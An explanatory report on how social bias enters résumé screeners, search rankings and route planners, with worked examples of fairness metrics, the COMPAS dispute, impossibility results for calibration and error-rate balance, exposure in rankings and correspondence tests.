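# How data, features and labels carry social bias into search rankings and classifiers

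## How search rankings and classifiers are built

Search engines and hiring software learn from records of what people have done. A search engine learns from the links that searchers clicked, and a résumé screener learns from the applicants whom recruiters contacted, interviewed or hired. These records contain social patterns as well as useful information. If a firm passed over women for engineering jobs for twenty years, a program that faithfully reproduces its hiring decisions will pass over women too. Researchers call this algorithmic bias.

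Most of the examples in this report involve ranking systems or classifiers. A ranking system orders the results of a query, such as pages in a web search engine or candidates in a recruiter's search tool. A classifier assigns each case to a category, such as "interview" or "reject".

The study of bias in software had become an academic field by the late 1990s, according to Birhane (2026) in *Algorithmic Bias*, an article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. One of its starting points was Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 account of bias in computer systems, which distinguished three kinds. Preexisting bias has its roots in social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias appears only in the context of use. A hiring tool could have all three at once. Its training records might come from a prejudiced employer, its text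 reader might garble names with accents, and a company might use it in a country whose school system its designers never considered.

Some two decades later, Barocas and Selbst (2014) explained how social patterns enter systems that learn from data. Their essay *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, which the *California Law Review* published in 2016, argued that an employer can discriminate through data mining, the automated search for patterns in records, without anyone intending it. They were pessimistic about legal protection. Title VII, the US prohibition of employment discrimination, covers unintended harm through the doctrine of disparate impact, which concerns practices that fall harder on one group whatever the employer's intent. But an employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity if it predicts job performance, and the purpose of data mining is to find predictors. Barocas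 and Selbst (2015) went through the technical half of the argument step by step in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, submitted to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The steps are easiest to see in a single system.

### A résumé screener from start to finish

Suppose a company advertises a programming job, receives 1,000 applications and can interview 20 people. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides the screening into five stages. Parsing extracts structured facts, such as jobs, dates and degrees, from free-form documents. Representation learning turns those facts into numbers. Scoring compares each applicant with the job description, short-listing orders the applicants by score, and a recruiter makes the final decision. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so the provider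 of such a system must document its design and data handling. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) notes that screening is the first algorithm most candidates meet in the hiring process. It also cites deployments that process about one résumé a second. At that rate, the 1,000 applications would take about seventeen minutes.

Social patterns can enter before the software runs. The company chooses where to advertise, and an advertisement on a site whose readers are mostly young men will bring in mostly young men. If the recruiter searches a database instead of waiting for applications, software makes the first selection. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, describe the usual process, in which the system retrieves a pool of people in response to a request, filters the pool by explicit rules, and uses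 a model to rank whoever remains. The model ranks only this remaining group, called the candidate set, so even a perfect model cannot recover a qualified person whom retrieval missed, perhaps because of a scanning error or a rare job title.

People also write the filter rules. A rule that requires unbroken employment dates removes people who took years out to raise children. Zhao and Wei warn in particular against treating missing information as negative. A résumé that doesn't mention work authorisation leaves the question open, but a crude filter will treat the omission as a "no".

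The designer next chooses the features, which are the pieces of information about each applicant that the system uses as input, and decides how finely to record them. Many employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university. Barocas and Selbst told the commission that this reputation may indicate very little about job skills, and that members of some protected groups graduate from the famous schools at lower rates. Such a coarse feature makes the assessment less accurate for those groups. More detailed information would help, but it costs money to collect.

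A feature can also be accurate and still introduce bias. Evolv, a company that sold software for predicting which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, this distance can also carry information about race, which makes it a proxy feature. Evolv dropped it, but other companies kept using it. Deleting a protected attribute such as race or sex does not remove that information from the data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, explain that other features also encode it. For example, a first name can reveal an applicant's gender, and so can a combination of details that would not reveal it individually.

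Most of a résumé is prose, so the screener needs a way to compare texts. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) compares two methods. The older one counts how many of the job's required keywords appear in the résumé and advances applicants who reach a fixed minimum. With a minimum of three, an applicant who mentions Python, SQL and statistics gets through. An applicant who "led a team of six" gets no credit for the keyword "project management", because the words differ. The newer method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent texts, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *a* is the list for the résumé and *b* the list for the job description, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖). It equals 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they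 are at right angles. Embeddings can handle synonyms, but they depend on the text that the embedding model learned from, which the employer did not choose and usually has not seen. If that text mostly pairs engineering with men, a résumé that mentions a women's chess club may score as slightly less similar to an engineering job description.

Training then requires a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Personnel files don't record who is a "good employee", so someone has to define the term, and Barocas and Selbst stress that each reasonable definition can affect protected groups differently. A company might use managers' ratings as the label. If its managers have given lower ratings to disabled staff who performed as well as their colleagues, the model will learn to predict those ratings as if they were accurate. Ceccon and colleagues call this kind of systematic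 distortion label bias.

LinkedIn's tool for recruiters shows that a label can be a poor measure of ability. *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (2018) describes the most important business outcome as a candidate replying positively to a recruiter's message. This outcome suits a product that makes introductions because it captures interest on both sides, but it is only a proxy for how well the candidate would do the job. If recruiters write to older candidates less often, older candidates will have fewer positive outcomes regardless of their ability. Missing applications are just as hard to interpret. Zhao and Wei note that a person who did not apply for a job may never have seen it, may not have wanted it, may have expected a rejection, or may have been unsuitable.

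Training adjusts the model's settings to make its scores match past labels as closely as possible. People choose which past cases to use. If the files include only a few older employees, and they excelled with different credentials from their younger colleagues, the model will mostly learn to give high scores to the younger group's credentials.

Suppose a simple model trained on past interview decisions gives every applicant a starting score of 0.2, adds 0.1 for each year of experience and subtracts 0.3 for a gap in employment. Anna has five years of experience and no gap, so she scores 0.7. Beth has five years and a gap and scores 0.4, while Carol has seven years and a gap and scores 0.6. A classifier compares each score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, Anna and Carol get interviews and Beth does not. A ranking system sorts the applicants by score, listing Anna first, then Carol,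 then Beth. If the recruiter has time for only one interview, Carol misses out despite having two more years of experience than Anna. The model has no feature for sex, but if women in this labour market have more gaps because they do more of the childcare, the 0.3 penalty falls mainly on them. The person who sets the threshold or the length of the shortlist then determines how many women the penalty excludes.

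Finally, a recruiter reads the shortlist, and the company decides how much the recruiter sees and how freely they may overrule the order. A known weakness of this safeguard is automation bias, which Google's machine-learning glossary defines as favouring an automated recommendation over other information, even when the automated system makes errors. A hurried recruiter who opens only the top twenty files will miss a strong applicant ranked 40th. The resulting interviews and hires may then become labels for the next version of the model.

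Large language models can combine much of this sequence. Punzi and colleagues observe that a single prompt can cover parsing, representation and scoring, with no training on the employer's own records. Such a model learns to predict text from a large body of writing, and its developers then adjust it to follow instructions. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a language model assesses new résumés and produces judgments that recruiters can consult when they decide who advances. Human choices still affect the results through the wording of the prompt and the developer's training data. If the prompt asks for "cultural fit", the meaning of that phrase comes from text that the employer didn't choose. An employer that rents a closed model can't inspect how it works, but can delete one item at a time from a résumé and see how the score changes.

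### The same parts in web search

Engineers modelled recruiters' search tools largely on web search engines. *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* (2018) lists efficient indexing, candidate selection and several passes of scoring as essential parts, all of them familiar from web search. The main difference is that a good match in recruiting also depends on whether the candidate wants the job.

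A web search engine starts with an index, a stored database of pages that corresponds to the pile of applications. According to Google's guide for site owners, automated programs discover many new pages by following links from pages they already know. Designers who rely on links to find pages therefore favour communities that other sites already link to. Some pages are left out because the site requires a login or blocks the programs, and Google does not guarantee that any page it processes will be indexed. When a query arrives, retrieval narrows the index to a candidate set, and ranking models order the set using hundreds of factors. Some describe the page, such as its language. Others describe the searcher, such as location and device, which is why a search for bicycle repair shops gives different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. In a segregated city, a searcher's location is also correlated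 with race and income.

The labels come from searchers and paid raters. Details that companies normally keep private emerged in the US government's antitrust case against Google, in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ordered the company to share some of its data with competitors. One Google system, Navboost, is in effect a large table of queries and clicks, built from 13 months of worldwide use. A larger log, Glue, also records data such as how long a user hovers over a result. RankEmbed, a ranking model that uses embeddings, is trained on search logs and the scores that human raters give to results.

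Treating a click as a sign of quality is also a human choice. If people who search for pictures of a chief executive mostly click on men, the log will record pictures of men as the better answer. This happens even if the page showed them few women to click on. Human raters avoid this problem, but their scores depend on who they are and on the instructions the company gives them.

### Three meanings of "bias"

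People who argue about such systems often mean different things by "bias". To a statistician, bias is systematic error. A screener that overestimates every applicant's likely stay by six months is biased in this sense, although it may treat all groups alike. In measurements of algorithms, bias usually means a difference between groups. For example, the screener might shortlist 30 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women, or make more mistakes about one group than the other. In ordinary speech, bias is a criticism and means that somebody is unfairly disadvantaged. Birhane's definition covers all three senses, since it includes outcomes that are "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate".

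Barocas and Selbst distinguished models that discriminate because they are "not good enough" from models that discriminate because they are "too good". The coarse university feature is a problem of the first kind, because it leads to errors about people from some groups. Distance from work is a problem of the second, because it may predict resignations correctly and still shut out the residents of a segregated neighbourhood. The resulting difference between groups does not come from statistical error. No calculation on the data can settle whether that difference is unfair, which requires a moral or legal argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* holds that this is the familiar argument about fairness applied to a new setting, and that it involves no special moral notion.

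From here on, a measured bias is a difference between groups, and any claim that the difference is unfair comes with its own reasons.

Researchers study how such differences arise in several ways. They use formal analysis to derive what a learning system will do under stated assumptions, and they plant known biases in training data to test whether real models behave that way. Neither method measures how common the problem is in working systems. To find out, researchers have inspected a few deployed systems from within and audited search engines and job advertising from outside, where they can see the results but seldom the cause. Others have sent language models pairs of résumés that differ only in signals such as a name. This isolates the signal's effect on the score but doesn't show what an employer would do with that score. Employers' records, legally required audits and lawsuits provide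 the evidence closest to actual hiring decisions, though companies control most of the data. Trials of remedies also provide evidence, because changing one part of a system can show how much that part contributed.

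## How bias is measured

Suppose a screener handles applications from 100 men and 100 women. Fifty of the men are qualified for the job, and the screener selects 40 of them along with 10 unqualified men. Forty of the women are qualified, and it selects 28 of them along with 7 unqualified women. Whether the screener appears to treat the sexes equally depends on which fraction one calculates.

| Measure | Calculation | Men | Women |
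|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | selected ÷ everyone in the group | 50/100 = 50% | 35/100 = 35% |
| True positive rate | qualified and selected ÷ all qualified | 40/50 = 80% | 28/40 = 70% |
| False positive rate | unqualified and selected ÷ all unqualified | 10/50 = 20% | 7/60 = 11.7% |
| Precision | qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 40/50 = 80% | 28/35 = 80% |

The selection rate is the easiest to obtain, because it doesn't require knowing who is qualified. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.80 suggests that a selection procedure deserves a closer look. New York City's audit law for hiring software also uses impact ratios. Computer scientists often mistake the four-fifths rule for a legal test of discrimination, according to *Limitations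 of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, an article in a Georgetown law journal. The rule can also flag differences that may be due to chance and miss differences that almost certainly are not. An employer who interviews 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.60, but chance could easily produce that. An employer who interviews 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women passes with 0.82, although chance cannot plausibly explain a difference of 900 interviews.

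The other three rates require knowing whether each applicant is qualified. The true positive rate matters most to qualified people because it is their chance of selection, which here is 80 percent for men and 70 percent for women. A recruiter who reads the shortlist will notice only the precision, which is 80 percent for both groups. The denominators are easy to confuse. The 7 unqualified women on the shortlist are 20 percent of the selected women, but the false positive rate is 11.7 percent, their share of all unqualified women.

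In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calls equal precision "predictive parity". Error rate balance, also called equalized odds, means that the groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The false negative rate is 100 percent minus the true positive rate, so it is 20 percent for the men and 30 percent for the women. Equal selection rates are called statistical parity or demographic parity. The screener has predictive parity but neither of the other two properties.

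### Why the rates cannot all match

An engineer might hope to fix the screener so that every row of the table shows the same figure twice. Arithmetic rules this out. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, often called the base rate. Out of every 100 people in the group, the screener selects 100 × *p* × (true positive rate) who are qualified and 100 × (1 − *p*) × (false positive rate) who are not. Precision fixes the proportion between these two numbers. At 80 percent precision, for example, there is one unqualified person on the shortlist for every four qualified ones. In general there are (1 − precision)/precision unqualified people for each qualified one, and rearranging gives the formula that Chouldechova published:

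false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

This comes to 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 for the men and 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.117 for the women, as in the table. The screener's designer can adjust every term except *p*. When *p* differs between groups, an imperfect screener with the same precision and true positive rate for both groups must have different false positive rates.

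Each way of adjusting the example equalises some measures but leaves others unequal. If the screener selects 32 of the 40 qualified women, their true positive rate rises to 80 percent and matches the men's. At 80 percent precision, the screener also selects 8 unqualified women, so the women's false positive rate is 13.3 percent, compared with 20 percent for men. Selecting 12 unqualified women would equalise the false positive rates too, but precision for women would fall to 32/44, or 73 percent. Their selection rate would still be only 44 percent, because there are fewer qualified women to select. To select 50 women with 80 percent precision, the screener would have to pick all 40 qualified women while still missing a fifth of the qualified men. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether the base rates differ before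 enforcing equal selection rates.

### The COMPAS dispute

This arithmetic became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a program sold by the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. A positive is unfavourable here, so a false positive is a defendant whom COMPAS rated as higher risk but who was not arrested again. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the false positive rate as 45 percent for black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. Among defendants who were arrested again, COMPAS had rated 28 percent of the black defendants and 48 percent of the white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against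 black people.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure and that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's own tables show similar precision, at 63 percent for black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. Both sides' calculations were correct. In these data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had a new arrest, and Chouldechova's formula shows that when these rates differ, error rates must also differ if precision is equal.

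Chouldechova also calculated what would happen if COMPAS had to lower its false positive rate for black defendants to the white rate while its precision stayed at 59 percent. It would miss about 70 percent of the black defendants who went on to a new arrest, up from 28 percent. Some critics thought that ProPublica had set the threshold for "higher risk" too low, but she found a large imbalance at a stricter threshold too. Criminal history did not fully explain the imbalance. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black people as for white people, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

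*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data processing mistake had inflated ProPublica's two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake affected precision, which depends on the proportion of people who reoffend. ProPublica's main finding still held, because the mistake barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, each of which is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

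### The same conflict in scores

Many systems produce a probability and leave the decision to someone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan considered three conditions for such scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Calibration within groups requires every score to match the share of people with that score who are qualified, in each group. For example, 70 percent of the men who score 0.7 must be qualified, and so must 70 percent of the women who score 0.7. Balance for the positive class requires qualified men and qualified women to have the same average score. Balance for the negative class requires the same for unqualified men and women. They proved that a scoring system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

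The screener example can illustrate the core of the proof. Let *x* be the average score of unqualified people and *y* the average score of qualified people. The balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same for both sexes. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of qualified people in it. So for the men 50*x* + 50*y* = 50, and for the women 60*x* + 40*y* = 40. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every qualified person scores 1 and everybody else 0. If 50 of the women were qualified, the two equations would be identical and other solutions would exist. One of them gives everybody a score of 0.5, which meets all three conditions but is useless because it doesn't separate qualified people from unqualified ones.

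The proof does not depend on software, so the same limit applies to a panel of human recruiters. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups' base rates are almost equal.

How large the violations must be is the subject of Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. For scores that are accurate on average over the whole population, they proved that the calibration gaps and balance gaps, suitably weighted, add up to a fixed total:

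total = mean squared error × (group's share of the qualified − group's share of the unqualified)

In the example, men make up 55.6 percent of the qualified applicants and 45.5 percent of the unqualified, a difference of 0.101. The screener's decisions can be read as probabilities of being qualified, 0.80 for anyone selected and 0.19 for anyone rejected (22 of the 115 rejected applicants were qualified). The mean squared error is then 0.157. Multiplying the two figures gives a total of about 0.016. Differences in true and false positive rates account for about 86 percent of this total. The rest comes from a small difference among the rejected applicants, of whom 20 percent of the men and 18 percent of the women were qualified.

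A more accurate model therefore has less total unfairness of these kinds. When Elzayn and Goldin trained models on the COMPAS data, the total fell as they added features. Standard fairness corrections tended to reduce one gap and enlarge another, and they often raised the total by making the predictions worse. However, a gap that favours men can cancel one that favours women, so a small total doesn't guarantee small gaps.

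Some approaches avoid the limits set by the theorems. Elzayn and Goldin cite work by Reich and Vijaykumar, who enforce calibration on the scores and equal error rates on the decisions based on them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that *p* is fixed. If people adjust their behaviour partly in response to the classifier, a suitable rule can achieve both equal precision and equal error rates. That may be realistic for a training programme that takes years to change who is qualified, but it doesn't help an employer who has to sort 200 applications within days.

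### Which measure should count

A system usually cannot satisfy every measure, so people have to argue for one. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends calibration with a thought experiment. Each person receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and goes at random to one of two rooms. A procedure predicts heads if the labeled chance is above one half, and tails otherwise. Hedden takes the fairness of this procedure as a basic premise. Suppose room A contains 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125, while room B contains 10 with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, each room has ten heads and ten tails. Yet the false positive rate is 30 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B, and the false negative rates are 10 and 40 percent. A fair procedure can therefore have unequal error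 rates even when base rates are equal. Of the statistical criteria Hedden examines, only calibration remains a plausible requirement of fairness.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, objects that calibration concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. She prefers to compare each group's ratio of wrongful selections to wrongful rejections. In the earlier example, the screener wrongly selects 10 men and wrongly rejects 10, while it wrongly selects 7 women and wrongly rejects 12. Its mistakes about women are therefore more often rejections of qualified candidates. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect a problem, perhaps in the data, but not as unfair in itself.

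*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) identifies a further weakness of calibration. Each applicant belongs to many groups at once, so a score calibrated for some groups may not "mean the same thing" for everyone, as calibration's defenders say it does. A score of 0.7 may be calibrated for women and for men and still be wrong for women over 50, or for women over 50 who trained abroad. For any imperfect system, one can define a group of exactly the people it gets wrong, and the scores will be miscalibrated within that group. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, so calibration by sex does not establish how good a particular woman's score is as evidence about her.

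Hedden's coin example proves that a difference in error rates is not enough to show that a system is unfair. It is less helpful for judging a real system. The predictions are worse in room B because its coins are closer to even, and nobody can improve on the labels. An employer can often improve its predictions by collecting information that suits the applicants it currently misjudges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view from Lazar and Stone, who hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve that accuracy without making predictions for others unreasonably worse.

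Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that a violation of calibration can be unfair in one setting and acceptable in another, and that arguments from single examples do not generalise. This seems right for hiring and bail. In hiring, the qualified applicant whom the employer never interviews has the strongest complaint, so the true positive rate deserves particular attention. In a bail hearing, the strongest complaint belongs to the defendant who stays in jail but would have committed no crime, so the false positive rate is more urgent. Some critics doubt that any formula can settle these moral questions. Green and Hu wrote that treating a clash of statistics as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

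### Attention in a ranking

Bias in a ranking system has to be measured by position, because the system makes no yes-or-no decision. One simple measure compares a group's share of the top *k* places with its share of the candidate set. Suppose two men have relevance scores of 0.82 and 0.81, and two women have scores of 0.80 and 0.79. Women are half of the candidate set, but they have none of the top two places, a third of the top three and half of the top four. The result depends heavily on *k*, which should match the number of people a recruiter looks at.

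Measuring exposure avoids the sharp cut-off. Each position is weighted by the attention it is likely to receive, commonly using 1/log₂(1 + rank), a discount that search engineers also use to grade the quality of results. The first four positions have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. The men, in the first two positions, therefore have an average exposure of 0.82, and the women, in the next two, have 0.47, about 57 percent as much. Their average relevance differs by only 2.5 percent (0.795 against 0.815). The gap in exposure is much larger because a ranking has to put people in order even when their scores are close.

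One standard for this ranking is equal exposure, which would give both groups the same average attention. Another is exposure in proportion to relevance, which would give the women 97.5 percent of what the men get. No single ordering of these four people meets either standard. The most even orderings put the women second and third, or first and fourth, and still leave one sex with 79 percent of the other's exposure. A system could meet either standard only over many searches, by varying who comes first.

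The logarithmic discount assumes that readers give generous attention to lower-ranked results. If the recruiter stops after two names, the women get no exposure. Allocating attention in proportion to relevance also assumes that the relevance scores are accurate. If the model that produces them underrates women, women will get too little attention.

### Changing only the signals of group membership

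All these measures compare what happens to groups of different people. In a correspondence test, by contrast, researchers compare two versions of the same application. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, turned the idea into a formula:

correspondence gap = average of [*h*(*T*(*X*, male)) − *h*(*T*(*X*, female))]

Here *X* is an applicant's file, *h* is the model that scores it, and *T* is a procedure that rewrites the file so that the applicant appears to be a man or a woman. A long application can reveal the applicant's sex through more than the first name, so Isley and colleagues used language models to also change pronouns and titles, family terms such as "son", job titles such as "waitress", and membership of fraternities and sororities. They replaced each name with one taken from a past applicant who was from the same country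 and of the intended sex.

The correspondence gap measures whether a system treats like cases alike, while selection rates compare outcomes between groups, and the two measures can conflict. Beth, the applicant who lost 0.3 for a gap in employment, would still score 0.4 if her name were Ben, so the correspondence gap is zero even though the penalty falls mainly on women. If an employer instead added a few points to every application from a woman until the selection rates matched, the impact ratio would be 1, but the correspondence gap would show a preference for women.

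A correspondence gap also doesn't prove that the training labels were prejudiced, because a model may use signs of sex to fill in for information it lacks. Isley and colleagues explain that if female applicants to a school of public policy have done more public service, and the features don't record it, a model can learn to give higher scores for anything that marks an applicant as female. Their own model, trained on a master's programme's actual admissions scores, gave the female version of an application 0.64 points more on average, with a margin of 0.56, on a scale from 4 to 20. When they added a broader set of features, the gap almost disappeared.

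Counterfactual fairness, a more demanding standard, requires that a person's prediction be the same if that person had belonged to another group and everything that follows from group membership had changed accordingly. If Beth took her career break because mothers in her town are expected to stay at home, a male Beth might have had no break and a score of 0.7. The screener would then violate counterfactual fairness even though its correspondence gap is zero. Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2024) uses similar reasoning to connect the legal ideas of disparate treatment, which implies a direct causal link from the protected attribute to the outcome, and disparate impact, which requires only some causal path, however indirect.

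Applying the standard requires a causal model of how sex or race shapes a life, and hiring records alone can't establish that the model is correct. A philosophical objection is that race can't be changed while the rest of the person stays the same, because it affects where a child grows up, which school the child attends and how strangers react. If all of that changes too, it becomes unclear in what sense the result is the same applicant. A correspondence test changes the name on a résumé, not anybody's race or sex, so it withstands the objection if researchers report it as a test of how a system responds to signals. The objection still limits what they can infer about discrimination that built up before the application was written.

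### When the yardstick is biased

True positive rates, false positive rates, precision and calibration all depend on a record of who was qualified, so a biased record distorts them. Suppose that 50 of the 100 women are qualified, but managers recorded ten of them as unqualified, and that the screener selected two of those ten. The women's true positive rate is then 30/50, or 60 percent, but an auditor using the managers' record would calculate 70 percent. The women's precision is 30/35, or 86 percent, although the record showed equal precision for women and men. A larger share of the selected women than of the selected men is therefore qualified, which suggests that the women had to meet a higher standard. The difference in base rates that made the measures conflict also came from the record. Only the selection rate is unchanged, at 35 percent.

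The COMPAS data record arrests, although the outcome of interest is a new crime. Chouldechova notes that American police forces cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in the statistics available to her. Many people counted as false positives may therefore have committed a new crime without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often, neither ProPublica's error rates nor Northpointe's precision measures how well the program predicts actual crime.

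*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) points out that trying to make a model fairer by improving its calibration against a biased stand-in label, for instance by fitting a separate model for each group, can introduce unfairness on the outcome that matters. Its main example is a programme that used predicted health spending to choose patients for extra care. The predictions of spending were good for both black and white patients, so a test against spending showed no bias. Researchers discovered the bias when they compared the scores with the number of active chronic conditions and found that black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

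## Theory of search: missing candidates and learning from clicks

In artificial intelligence, "search" usually means finding a sequence of steps from a starting point to a goal. The standard example is a route planner, which *Problem Solving as Search*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, also uses. The states are places on a map, an action is a move along a road between places, and the goal is the destination. A cost function adds up whatever the planner should keep low, such as distance, time, energy or money. A city has too many possible routes to try them all, so the planner uses a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost from each place, to decide what to explore first.

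Each of these parts can introduce a social pattern. Suppose the shortest route from a station to a clinic is 400 metres and includes a flight of steps, while another route is 600 metres and has a ramp. If the map doesn't record steps, the planner will send everyone by the shorter route, including people in wheelchairs. Changing the cost function can't help, because the planner has no data about steps.

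If the designer adds the steps to the map but the cost function counts only an average walker's travel time, the planner will still choose routes that use them. A planner can also harm people who never use it. *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of a congested main road, where a system that always recommends the quickest route will send drivers down side streets until those are congested too. This saves a few drivers a few minutes but affects many more people.

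The effect of a heuristic depends on the search method. Straight-line distance never exceeds the true remaining distance, so it is what the textbook's section on heuristic search calls an admissible heuristic. With such a heuristic, A* (pronounced "A star"), which explores partial routes in order of distance so far plus estimated remaining distance, is sure to find a shortest route. Some faster methods give up this guarantee. Greedy best-first search uses only the estimate and, according to the textbook, may fail to find a solution that exists. A planner that saves memory by keeping only its three most promising partial routes can also miss one. If the ramp is behind the station, the step-free route begins by leading away from the clinic, and the planner may drop it before reaching the ramp.

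### Bias among equally good plans

Two workshop papers from 2024 formally define bias for planners, the programs that carry out this kind of search. In *Bias in Planning Algorithms*, Frank, Paredes and colleagues define a planner as biased if it does not return every solution with equal probability. They measure the bias as the distance between the planner's actual probabilities and equal ones. A deterministic planner, which always gives the same answer to the same problem, is therefore biased whenever a problem has more than one solution.

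One way to measure the distance is log *N* − *H*, where *N* is the number of solutions and *H* is the entropy of the planner's choices, which measures how unpredictable they are. With four equally good routes and logarithms to base 2, a planner that always returns the same route has a bias of 2, one that picks between two routes with equal probability has a bias of 1, and one that picks among all four with equal probability has a bias of 0.

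The companion paper, *Planning Bias* by Paredes, Frank and colleagues, shows how A* can exclude a good route. In its example, two routes run from the start to a junction, one through place *i* and one through place *j*, and then share the last step to the goal. Every step has length 1, so the true remaining distance is 2 from both *i* and *j*. The heuristic estimates it as 0.5 from *i* and 1.75 from *j*, so A* explores *i* first and reaches the junction that way. When A* later reaches the junction through *j*, it discards this equally long path as a duplicate. It therefore never returns the route through *j*, although that route is just as good and its estimate was more accurate.

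Tossing a coin at each duplicate doesn't solve the problem, because it can favor the path found last. If A* finds three equally good paths to the junction, the first two each go through two tosses and the third only one, so their chances of being kept are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Adjusting the odds to the number of paths found so far would correct this, but A* usually stops before it has found them all.

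This definition is useful for ties, such as when a candidate search orders equally scored people by registration date and so always puts the same people last. It is less useful for judging fairness between groups. Suppose a company has four equally cheap delivery plans, of which three use trucks and one uses an aeroplane. An unbiased planner would give the work to truck drivers three times out of four, whether or not that is fair to the pilots. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't capture bias as people experience it, and give drivers and pilots as an example.

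The definition also takes the planner's model of the world as given. Paredes and colleagues point out that a model without right turns will never produce a route with a right turn, and they treat this as separate from planning bias. A planner that chose evenly among all the routes on its map would therefore count as unbiased even if the map left out every ramp.

Frank and colleagues thought that a truly unbiased planner might need to list every solution, which can take exponential time. In *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025) avoid listing them by translating the problem into a logical formula, then compiling that formula into a form that makes solutions easy to count and sample evenly. The translation can be very slow in the worst case, but their tool handled problems with trillions of plans. It can also calculate the share of plans that contain a given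 action, such as using a truck. That share is closer to what drivers and pilots would want to know, though people would still have to decide what the share should be.

### People the ranker never receives

In candidate search, a filter that runs before the ranker can remove qualified people, and the ranker cannot restore them. Suppose 50 men and 50 women are qualified for a job, and a rule against employment gaps removes 5 of these men and 15 of these women. Even a perfect ranker can then return only 45 of the men and 35 of the women, so the true positive rate of the whole system is at most 90 percent for men and 70 percent for women. An auditor who tested only the ranker could find a rate of 100 percent for both.

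How much the ranker can compensate for the filter depends on the number of interviews. With 20 interviews, it can still choose ten qualified men and ten qualified women, although the 15 women the filter removed have no chance. With 90, it can't find more than 35 qualified women. It could then equalise the true positive rates only by stopping at 35 qualified men too, passing over ten others without helping any woman.

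Wang and Joachims (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, call such a candidate set "irrecoverably unfair". They add that later corrections typically allocate attention in proportion to what the first stage selected, which in this example would mean treating 35/80, or 44 percent, as the women's fair share. They instead give each group its own cut-off, low enough for the candidate set to contain a target number of relevant items from that group with high probability. If the first-stage model is bad at recognising good candidates from one group, that group's list becomes longer. The company then needs more computing time, but the group doesn't lose places. In simulations with Microsoft search data, this method consistently met its targets, but it requires knowing everyone's group.

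First-stage models are often less accurate than the rankers that follow them because they must search the whole database quickly. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (2021) found that the two stages significantly affect each other's performance, so testing each stage separately may not predict how well they work together.

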